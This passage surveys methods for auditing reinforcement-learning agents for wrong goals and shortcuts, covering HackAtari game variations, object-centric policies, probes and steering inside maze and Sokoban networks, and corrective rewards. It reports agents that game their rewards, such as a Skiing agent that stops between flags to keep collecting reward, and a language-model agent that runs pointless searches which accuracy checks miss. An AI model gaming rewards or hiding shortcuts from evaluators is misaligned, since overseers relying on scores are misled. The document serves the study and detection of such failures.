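The HackAtari researchers treat the drops as evidence that agents "consistently learn misaligned policies". They argue that because people find the variations no harder, an agent that fails must have been choosing its actions for the wrong reasons. That follows if "wrong reasons" means relying on any regularity that held in training and then broke, but it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing a different goal.

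In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields one pixel to the right cut the score of an agent trained with the DQN algorithm from 4,173 to 1,314. It is hard to name a goal that would explain this drop. More likely, the agent had learned responses to very specific images, and its skill broke down when the images changed. The score of an agent trained with PPO rose slightly after the same change.

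The format of the input can cause similar failures even when the objects are correct. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared absolute coordinates, which give each object's place on the screen, with relative ones, which give its place in relation to the player:

$$\Delta p_i=p_i-p_{\text{player}}$$

In Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right has the same relative coordinates wherever the player is. Its absolute coordinates change with the player's location, so an agent that uses them has to learn the same response again for each location. The researchers trained two kinds of network on both formats, along with a pixel agent, and measured how much performance each agent lost on HackAtari variations and when the whole scene shifted.

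| Input and network | Loss on HackAtari | Loss after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates, transformer | 30% | 50% |
| Absolute coordinates, simple network | 62% | 44% |
| Relative coordinates, transformer | 4% | about 1% |
| Relative coordinates, simple network | 7% | 5% |
| Pixels | 7% | 88% |

The shift keeps all the distances between objects the same, so an agent with relative coordinates receives the same input as it would without the shift. The other agents' losses show that the numbers or pictures they received had become unfamiliar, unless their goal was to reach a fixed place on the screen. The pixel agent's 7% loss on HackAtari is far smaller than the losses in the 2025 study. The two studies used different games and variations and measured losses differently, so neither figure is a general rate for pixel agents.

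The object that positions are measured from also affects performance. In a simple game of tag, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when positions were relative to the player, and 1.4 times when they were relative to a fixed landmark. An auditor who saw only the second score might wrongly conclude that the agent wasn't trying to catch the target, when it may not have learned how.

To show that an agent has a wrong goal, an auditor has to record what it does as well as its score. In the safer Kangaroo game, for example, an agent that stays on the bottom floor and punches at nothing would score zero, and so would one that walks into walls. The first would support the view that the agent had learned to punch monkeys rather than rescue the joey, while the second would only show that the agent was lost.

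The auditor could also run a control variation that looks just as unfamiliar but preserves the correlation the agent is suspected of relying on. For the Pong test, the auditor could make the opponent's paddle longer but still let it follow the ball. If the agent copes with the longer paddle but fails when the opponent freezes, the failure probably comes from the broken correlation. If it fails both times, it may be bad at handling anything new.

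### Overriding one feature at a time

An auditor can also leave the game unchanged and change a value inside the agent. In a policy with named features, the auditor overwrites one of them, such as the coin's position, and records whether the action changes. Checks for leakage replace a predicted value with the true one, whereas here the auditor supplies a false one.

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, ran such a test on an agent that plays Go on a 7 × 7 board. Pravetz trained a neural network to play, then sorted its internal values into 64 clusters, which the paper calls concepts. A second policy chose moves using only the number of the current cluster. In each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the cluster number with five others in turn. The move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 cases.

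Pravetz takes this as proof that the concepts cause the agent's moves, but the design guarantees that they do because the second policy has no other input. The rate could be zero only if the policy responded the same way to every cluster number tested. The very small p-value (8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶) is consistent with a comparison against a rate of 50%, which is not the rate expected of a policy that ignored its concepts.

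In a second, more informative experiment, Pravetz replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular cluster was active. The full policy won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

| Cluster with random moves | Share of positions | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

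The agent used cluster 47 about twice as often as cluster 16 but depended on it much less. An auditor who starts with the most frequently used rules, or prunes the rest, could therefore overlook an important one.

These clusters would be of limited use in a goal audit, because nobody knows what cluster 16 means. The groupings also changed when Pravetz repeated the sorting with different random seeds. Their agreement score was 0.214, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Winning games is also weak evidence of strategy here, because in another of Pravetz's experiments, a policy that responded the same way to every position beat GnuGo 97.2% of the time. When Pravetz applied the method to the Atari game Breakout, the resulting policies played no better than random.

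With named features, an auditor can predict whether the agent's behavior will change and in which direction. Suppose the coin and the wall are both to the agent's right in a CoinRun state, and the auditor overwrites the coin's position to put it on the left. An agent heading for the coin should turn left, and one heading for the wall should keep going right. The auditor can repeat this test in thousands of stored states without building any new levels.

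Such edits can create impossible states. If the auditor changes the coin's position but not "distance to coin", the policy receives contradictory values, and its response may reveal little about the agent's goal. The auditor should therefore recompute every relation that depends on the edited object. The test also covers only one decision at a time. An agent might turn towards the coin once and still end up at the wall, so if overriding a feature suggests a goal, the auditor still needs to check it with a full run in a changed level.

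### How strong does a correlation have to be?

With many features, an auditor cannot test every correlation. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strong a correlation had to be before an agent learned a shortcut. Their agent was a language model with 7 billion parameters that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code.

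In the main experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as an instruction to put the final answer between two tags. They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. The effect of the cue is the difference in how often the agent searched:

$$\Delta=P(\text{search}\mid\text{problem with cue})-P(\text{search}\mid\text{same problem without cue})$$

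For the answer-tag cue, the researchers also varied the percentage of cued training questions that were paired with searching. The table shows the effect on two sets of mathematics problems, in percentage points.

| Share of cued questions that went with searching | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
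| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut was clear at 80% and above and had largely vanished at 70%. This looks like a threshold, but the evidence is limited to one cue, one model and one training run at each level. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the same threshold would appear elsewhere.

In CoinRun and the grid-worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, breaking the pattern in 1% to about 10% of levels was enough to prevent the wrong goal. But the language model still learned the shortcut when 20% of the cued questions broke the pattern. These experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but an auditor can't choose one cut-off and ignore every correlation below it. It makes more sense to start with the strongest correlations, such as the one between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, and work down as far as time allows.

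When the researchers put code-related cues on the mathematics problems instead, the agent learned hardly any shortcut, even though the cues were just as reliable. During training, its accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had barely improved on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only once it can use the tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points, while cues that suggested a search raised it by up to 39.2.

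The agent's accuracy didn't always reveal the shortcut. With a "[REFERENCE]" tag as the cue, the agent searched on 9.5% of DeepMath problems instead of 1.8%, but its accuracy was 56.4% with the tag and 57.8% without it. It could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. An auditor who checked only the answers would probably have missed the shortcut, but counting the searches would have exposed it.

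## Auditing agents that have no built-in object state

How much object-centric states help depends on how much auditors can learn without them. Researchers have learned a good deal about the goals of a few agents that have neither an object list nor readable rules, by offering them choices and examining the numbers inside their networks.

### Offering a pixel agent two objects at a time

Brown and Young tested 108 maze agents with pairs of objects. Twelve had learned to reach a single object, one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that the researchers trained further on a second object, which was always red or black. Some of the test objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been rewarded for reaching, and an agent could run out of time without reaching either object.

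Training gave these agents no reason to choose consistently, since they had only ever been rewarded for one object at a time. To see whether they did, the researchers used Elo scores, which come from chess ratings. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If A leads by 200 points, the agent should pick A 76% of the time. "Neither" is also an option, with its score fixed at zero, so a negative score means that the agent usually leaves the object alone.

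This model fits only agents whose odds of choosing one option over another multiply. If an agent picks A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C four times as often, it must pick A over C twelve times as often to fit. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not fit.

These scores were 89.73% accurate on the held-back quarter of the pairings, averaged over 298 agents, including 190 trained with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. The average leaves out near-ties, where the agent's rates for the two objects were within 10 percentage points of each other. It therefore isn't a success rate over all 276 pairings, but it is good evidence that the agents had stable preferences.

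The agents' preferences would be hard to guess from the reward. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses much more than red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Among agents with one training stage, the cross shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it hardly learned to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. An auditor who knew only the last stage of training would misjudge the goals of both agents that were trained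 in two stages.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences without testing the agent, using a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the network with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. A list φ of ten zeros and ones records an object's colour and shape. The object's value v, and the probability p that the agent reaches it when nothing else is on offer, are

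$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The matrix S determines how much training on one feature affects the others. For each stage of training, the simulation adjusts w step by step to increase

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p)$$

where p is now the probability of reaching that stage's goal object, and h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The uncertainty term stops the value from growing forever. It levels off at v = 1/τ, and with the fitted τ of 0.698 the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

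Each stage changes the value of other objects according to their similarity to the goal, as measured by S. If values start at zero, the published matrix implies that after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond has 29%.

The same arithmetic reproduces the effects of a second training stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond keeps about 91% of that object's value after a second stage on a red cross, because the two objects have little in common. An agent trained on a red diamond already gives a red cross 42% of its final value, so it has less to learn in the second stage, and the cross shape gains less value. The calculation works less well for the red-diamond agent itself, giving a blue diamond and a red cross nearly equal values although the real agent clearly preferred red.

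The method fits one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents. The table shows how often the method and two cruder versions of it predicted the preferred object, again leaving out near-ties.

| Version of the method | Correct, three outcomes | Correct, ignoring "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| All stages, order ignored | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

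The earlier stage clearly matters, but its position in the sequence adds little on average. These percentages describe the same agents that the method was fitted to, but overfitting is a small worry because the method has so few fitted numbers and so much data. When the researchers held back a quarter of the training histories, the prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the two-stage agents fairly well (an error of 0.185, against 0.378).

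An auditor could use this to decide which objects to test first. But it requires the full training history and a large family of similar agents to estimate S from, and an auditor who is given a single finished agent usually has neither.

### The auditor's vocabulary and the agent's

The researchers drew the objects, so they could describe every choice the agent made in terms like "red" and "cross" without finding anything in the network that corresponds to colour or shape. An auditor can therefore describe an agent's behaviour using object features even when the agent doesn't represent them. This removes one argument for object-centric states, since an auditor doesn't need them to state a hypothesis about a goal in human terms or to test it.

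The two vocabularies don't match perfectly. In the fitted matrix, training on diamonds also raises the value of circles and lowers that of rings. Each object occupies only 16 × 16 pixels, so the network may barely distinguish a diamond from a circle. Even the best possible scores for separate colours and shapes predicted the agents' choices less accurately than scores for whole objects (an error of 0.125 against 0.092). The agents therefore responded partly to combinations of colour and shape, or to something the labels don't capture.

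The results also call for caution because each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same algorithm and kind of network. The scores average over 100 random mazes per pair, so a preference that depended on where the objects were would not show up in them.

### Inside a network that sometimes ignores the cheese

Another maze agent showed such a preference. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a pixel-based network that the CoinRun researchers had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right.

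The group first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, at the square where the routes to the two places diverge. Three distances predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby, and the straight-line distance seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese as quickly as possible would have no use for the straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls.

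The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11%, so the channels seem to carry a little more information than the cheese's position.

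The researchers could also steer the agent. Setting a single number in one channel to +5.5 often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. This is a striking result for one change among 32,768 numbers, but several related attempts failed:

- The edit worked poorly for places far from the agent's usual path to the top right.
- Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly more than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that the group didn't find.
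- Subtracting the difference between the network's values with and without cheese made the agent ignore the cheese, but adding that difference didn't make it any keener.
- A similar vector for the top-right corner could strengthen the agent's attraction to the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction.

The last failure matters most for an audit. The 11 channels belong to the intended goal, the cheese. The group never located the part of the network responsible for the unintended goal, the top-right corner. They knew about that goal only because they knew where the cheese had been in training and had watched the agent go there.

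### Reading plans in Sokoban

Viewing a channel's values as an image works when the channel resembles a map. A more general tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a named concept in a network's internal values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent doesn't have to recognise objects in an image, because its input is a symbolic grid that gives the contents of each square, but the internal values of its policy network are still unlabelled.

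The researchers had to decide beforehand what to look for, and they chose two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it. Either could also be "never". The probes predicted both much better than similar probes that saw only the board. This comparison matters because a probe that does no better than one given only the board may be computing the answer rather than reading it from the agent.

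Put together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan, with arrows leading from boxes to targets. To check that the agent used it, the group added the vector w that the probe had learned for a class k to the network's values g at a chosen square:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activations to mark the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the right direction. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Getting it to push a box along the long route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of similar size worked in at most 34%.

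Edits failed more often when they were too weak or too strong, or when they left out the "never" marks. The agent also sometimes kept to its old plan when the researchers removed a wall during play to open a shorter route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a Sokoban agent of the same design that works from pixels. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 75 of them, mostly as parts of planned routes for boxes or for the agent. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% using earlier probes. For boxes, the two methods were close (86% and 83%). Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

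Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent prefers short routes. But their inspection also showed that the channels don't store the length of a route, which a behavioural test could easily miss. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network extends its plans a few squares at a time, so the shorter one connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

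Both groups mainly found plans, and a plan doesn't fully reveal a goal. We'd expect a line of arrows from a box to a target if the agent wants boxes on targets, but also if it wants them on squares of a particular colour and the targets always have that colour. Nobody doubted what the Sokoban agents were pursuing, so these experiments don't show that a probe can identify a goal that is in doubt.

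### When a probe finds only what is already in view

Looking for goals directly has been less successful. Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. One researcher trained probes on a Craftax agent to predict its next achievement, or the next item it would collect or craft. The probes were accurate, but probes that saw only the game state did just as well, because an agent's surroundings and inventory usually make its next task obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's activations didn't change what the agent pursued.

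Changing the network's weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows, and then moved the most-changed weights back into the original. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. This shows how few weights have to change to give the agent a new preference, but an auditor still wouldn't know what the original agent was pursuing.

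Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, while it navigated a grid written as text. They recovered an approximate map of the grid from the model's internal activations. A simple linear probe identified at most 39% of the squares correctly, and a more flexible one up to 76%. On average, the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off.

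They used the map to check whether the agent's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. About 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on the recovered map, which suggests that many came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a different goal. That distinction is useful for an audit, but the figure probably overstates how many mistakes the agent's beliefs explain. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong map will agree with the agent fairly often by chance. The rate was in fact highest in the grids with the fewest walls.

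Replacing values in a single layer had no effect on the agent's moves, so the researchers had to change all the layers at once. They found the clearest sign of an unintended goal through behaviour alone, in a test that depended on someone thinking to add a useless key to the grid. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

### Comparing the two routes

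An auditor can work with an agent designed to be readable, or test and probe an ordinary one. With object-centric states, most of the work comes before training, when people decode the game, write the relations and check the labels. Reading a small tree is then quick, and a developer who trains many agents on one game does most of this work only once. Someone who receives a finished pixel agent can't do this preparation, and a readable copy of the agent may not be faithful to the original.

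Behavioural tests need no access to the network and little human labour. Brown and Young ran 27,600 test episodes per agent, which is quick in a small maze but could be very slow with a robot. The number of object pairs grows quickly, from 276 for 24 objects to 4,950 for 100, although fitting the scores doesn't require every pair. Looking inside the network takes more skill. People can inspect 96 or 128 channels by eye, but they could hardly do the same with a large language model. None of these groups reported how many hours their work took, so any ranking by total effort would be a guess.

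Both routes require someone to know roughly what to look for. The designer of an object-centric agent has to list the objects before training. Brown and Young chose which colours and shapes to vary, and Bush and colleagues chose which concepts to probe for. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal values down into many features without being given names for them, let researchers postpone that choice. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to a small agent that has to work out from feedback which shape belongs in which bucket. Some of the features matched concepts in the task and others matched specific strategies. But the researchers already knew the structure of the task, so they had something to match the features to. As with slots, someone still has to name the features afterwards, and may not recognise all of them.

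The advantage of readable policies is that they make hypotheses easier to form. In the lava grid in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the researchers predicted from the agent's tree that it would fail before they tested it. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, started with an agent already known to misgeneralize, and they looked for the cheese because they knew it was the reward.

Either route can miss a feature that nobody thought of. If a CoinRun auditor never considers the end wall, the wall will be missing from the object list, the test pairings and the probes. The consequences differ, however, because a policy that receives only a list of objects cannot respond to anything outside it, except through leakage or through listed features that coincide with the missing one. The auditor therefore has a finite set of inputs to check.

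With an image network, an auditor can show that the agent responds to the coin but can't list everything else it might respond to. Even in the most thorough of these inspections, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the agent's 96 channels, and when they erased the stored values of the 37 channels that weren't part of the plan, the agent's success rate still fell by 10.5%.

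## Correcting the agent and auditing it again

When an audit finds a shortcut or a wrong goal, developers can retrain the agent on more varied levels, as Marton and colleagues did with their lava grid. If the state has named features, developers can also delete a feature so that the policy can't use it, or add a reward defined in terms of the features.

### Removing a feature

In a SCoBot, people can delete whole objects, single properties such as colour, relations such as distance, or actions. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the colour values in all nine of their games. In Pong they also deleted the opponent, which fixed the agent's shortcut. Such deletions also usually make training faster. The guided Kangaroo agents trained in 6 hours, and the unguided ones in 21.

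The deletion has to include any information the agent could use to reconstruct what was removed. If the developers had deleted only the distance between the two paddles, both paddles' heights would have stayed in the state, and a neural network could have recovered the distance by subtracting one from the other. Deleting the opponent removes its height and every relation that depends on it.

An agent can sometimes recover deleted information from what remains. Derstroff and colleagues tested relative coordinates, which remove the player's own position on the screen. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, this raised their transformer agent's typical score over 13 Atari games from 0.54 to 1.10. But they point out that most of these games contain objects that never move, which can serve as landmarks. If a fixed object is 40 pixels to the player's left, the agent has enough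 information to work out the player's position. That is useful for playing, but it would defeat a correction meant to hide that position.

Deleting a feature can also remove something the agent needs. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper about robots that follow instructions, notes that permanently discarding an input loses information that other tasks may require. It describes a more selective method that hides the wrist camera's view only while the gripper is closed.

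### Adding a reward

The reward that people can add to a SCoBot is a weighted sum of its relations:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t)=\sum_{g_t\in\Gamma_t}\alpha_{g_t}\,g_t$$

Γ is the list of relations at step t, g is the value of one of them, and α is the weight that people give it. The agent receives this sum on top of the game's own reward.

In an invented coin game, the developers give the distance to the coin a weight of −0.1 and the speed towards the coin a weight of 0.5. If the coin is six tiles away and the agent approaches it at one tile per step, the added reward for that step is −0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.1. If the agent stands still, the added reward is −0.6.

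Anyone can see from these weights what the developers wanted to encourage, but the agent may still learn something else. If the coin always lies at the end wall, running to the wall earns the same added reward as running to the coin. This kind of correction therefore suits cases where the original reward was wrong or too sparse. CoinRun's reward was already correct, so its agents needed different levels.

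Added rewards can also work outside games. Yang and colleagues gave their language model an extra reward for using tools only when a problem called for them. This cut the searches triggered by irrelevant cues to nearly zero, and accuracy was at least as high as without the cues.

### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing to the joey on the top floor, so they didn't complete the level.

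Delfosse and colleagues blame the reward function, which can give more total reward for punching than for the rescue. Since the agents did what was rewarded more, this isn't goal misgeneralization. More varied levels wouldn't help if punching brought more reward in all of them.

The scores suggest a second problem, which is that the joey is too far away for an agent to find by trial and error. The guided SCoBots, which did reach the joey, averaged 4,050 points and the unguided ones only 2,777, so the unguided agents would have scored more by climbing. Punching scores higher only for agents that are very good at it, such as the pixel agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that scored 13,525. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) trained agents from scratch without monkeys or coconuts. These agents had nothing to punch and still scored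 zero, while people averaged 12,200.

To correct the SCoBots, the researchers added a reward that they describe as based on the distance to the joey. The code they published never uses the joey's position. It numbers the floors from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom and rewards movement:

$$R^{\text{exp}}=\begin{cases}\Delta x-\Delta y/5 & \text{on floors 1 and 3}\\ -\Delta x-\Delta y/5 & \text{on floors 0 and 2}\end{cases}$$

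Here Δx is the kangaroo's movement to the right and Δy its movement downwards, in pixels. Walking 4 pixels to the right on the bottom floor earns 4, and climbing 5 pixels earns 1. With this reward, the agents achieved a level-completion score of 100%. The researchers had also removed some features and actions, including the actions that combine a punch with a move, so the score may not be due to the reward alone.

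The correction worked, but the agent's new goal is unclear. The agent gets reward for following a zigzag route that happens to end at the joey, so "reach the joey" and "follow the zigzag to the top" explain its success equally well. If someone moved the joey, the agent might walk past it, just as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

The added reward is also small. The screen is 160 pixels wide, so crossing all four floors and climbing between them earns at most about 670 points per level. An agent that could earn 13,000 points by punching might still do that instead.

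### Skiing

In Skiing, the problem is instead that the agent cannot easily learn which of its many moves earned its final reward. It loses a few points at every step, which penalises slow runs, and receives a large reward at the end for the gates it has passed. Without guidance, SCoBots and pixel agents both averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098.

Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags. The arithmetic explains why. If the flags are at positions 60 and 90, the two distances add up to 30 anywhere between them and to more than 30 outside. A skier who stops in the gate therefore gets the best possible value at every step. (This requires a minus sign that the published formula leaves out.)

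The researchers then added a reward for speed, and the agents' average score rose to −6,530. They describe this as human level, although the human score is −4,336. The agents closed about 83% of the gap between random and human scores.

### Rewards written by a language model

Writing such rewards takes expertise. *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write them. The model receives a short description of a game and its objects. It first writes functions for useful relations, such as whether two objects collide, then combines them into a reward function in Python and rescales the reward to lie between −1 and 1. In a simpler version, it writes the reward function directly.

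The agents themselves worked from pixels, so only the reward was readable. The table gives their average scores in the original games.

| Game | Trained on the game's reward | OCALM, relations first | OCALM, written directly | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

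Asking for relations first clearly helped in three of the four games, though each average covers only three training runs. The zero in Freeway came from a bug in the directly written code, which failed to identify the chicken the player controls.

Kaufmann and colleagues call the Seaquest result competitive, which overstates it, since the agent reached only 59% of the baseline's score. But the game's score may be the wrong measure here, because the agent was trained on a different reward. The model's reward gives twice as much for collecting a diver as for shooting an enemy, while the original game doesn't reward rescuing divers. An agent that did what the new reward encouraged could easily get a lower score in the original game.

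Reading the code reveals other unintended incentives. In Pong, the agent receives a reward of 0.1 when either its own paddle or its opponent's hits the ball. This gives it some reason to prolong rallies, though it still won most points.

The Skiing reward looks worse because it gives 0.5 at every step in which the skier is horizontally between two flags, whether or not the skier has reached them, and has no term for speed. A skier could stop in line with a gate and keep collecting the reward, much as the SCoBot did. This may be why the agent scored worse than random play, but the evidence is weak because the agent trained on the game's own reward also scored worse than random play.

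Kaufmann and colleagues describe the generated rewards as easy to understand, but they didn't test this with readers. They acknowledge that a model writing a reward in one attempt may lack information about how often each event happens, which it needs in order to balance the rewards for different events.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studies what happens when developers neutralise some of a model's shortcuts but not all of them. In a simplified model, every feature pushes the decision towards the right or the wrong answer with a fixed strength s. The decision is correct when the total M is positive:

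$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j$$

The core is the feature the model should use. Of the remaining shortcuts, one sum covers those that help in the given situation and the other covers those that mislead.

Suppose a CoinRun agent responds to the coin with strength 1.0, to the end wall with 1.2, and to arrows painted on the floor with 0.8. In a level where the wall is in the opposite direction from the coin and the arrows point to the coin, the total response toward the coin is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the agent goes to the coin. If the developers delete the arrows, the total falls to −0.2 and the agent goes to the wall. Its response to the wall is unchanged, but the arrows no longer offset it.

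If the developers delete the wall instead, the coin outweighs the arrows even when they mislead, so the agent is always right. It therefore makes sense to remove the strongest shortcut first. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst situation, though it can lower accuracy in others. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. The proof assumes that the shortcuts vary independently given the right answer, which is often false in games, and nobody has tested the result on agents.

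A correction can also make an old test uninformative. The repaired Pong agents could play against an invisible opponent, but the correction had deleted the opponent from their state, so hiding it didn't change their input. Passing the test confirmed that the deletion had worked but gave little evidence about what the agents were now pursuing. An auditor who expects the fix to work could easily end the audit after such a result, though no study has measured how often this happens.

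### A second audit

The corrected agent has a newly trained policy, so the auditor can't assume that findings about the old one still hold. A second audit can follow the same order as the first:

1. **Recheck the labels.** If the network learns its own concepts, deleting one can encourage leakage into the others. If the features come from the game's code, make sure that every relation involving the deleted object is gone.
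2. **Reread the policy.** Look for rules that use features correlated with the deleted one. After an added reward, check whether the rules mention the intended outcome. If no rule in the Kangaroo policy uses the joey's position, directly or through a relation, the agent is probably following a route.
3. **Rerun the old variations.** Include those that the first agent passed, because the correction may have exposed another shortcut. Record where the agent goes as well as its score. In Kangaroo without monkeys, for example, it should still climb to the joey.
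4. **Add variations aimed at the correction.** After deleting a feature, change the remaining ones separately and in pairs. With a core strength of 1.0 and two shortcuts of 0.6 each, the agent copes when either one misleads but fails when both do. After adding a reward, separate what it pays for from the intended outcome, for instance by moving the joey to the other end of the top floor.

The new variations should stay out of training. HackAtari warns that agents may overfit to a familiar set of variations, and developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes the same tests run a similar risk.

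Alavi's procedure changes each suspected feature in turn and stops when none of them affects the model's output significantly more than an edit known to be irrelevant does. An auditor could apply this stopping rule to an agent's action probabilities, but it covers only the features on the auditor's list.
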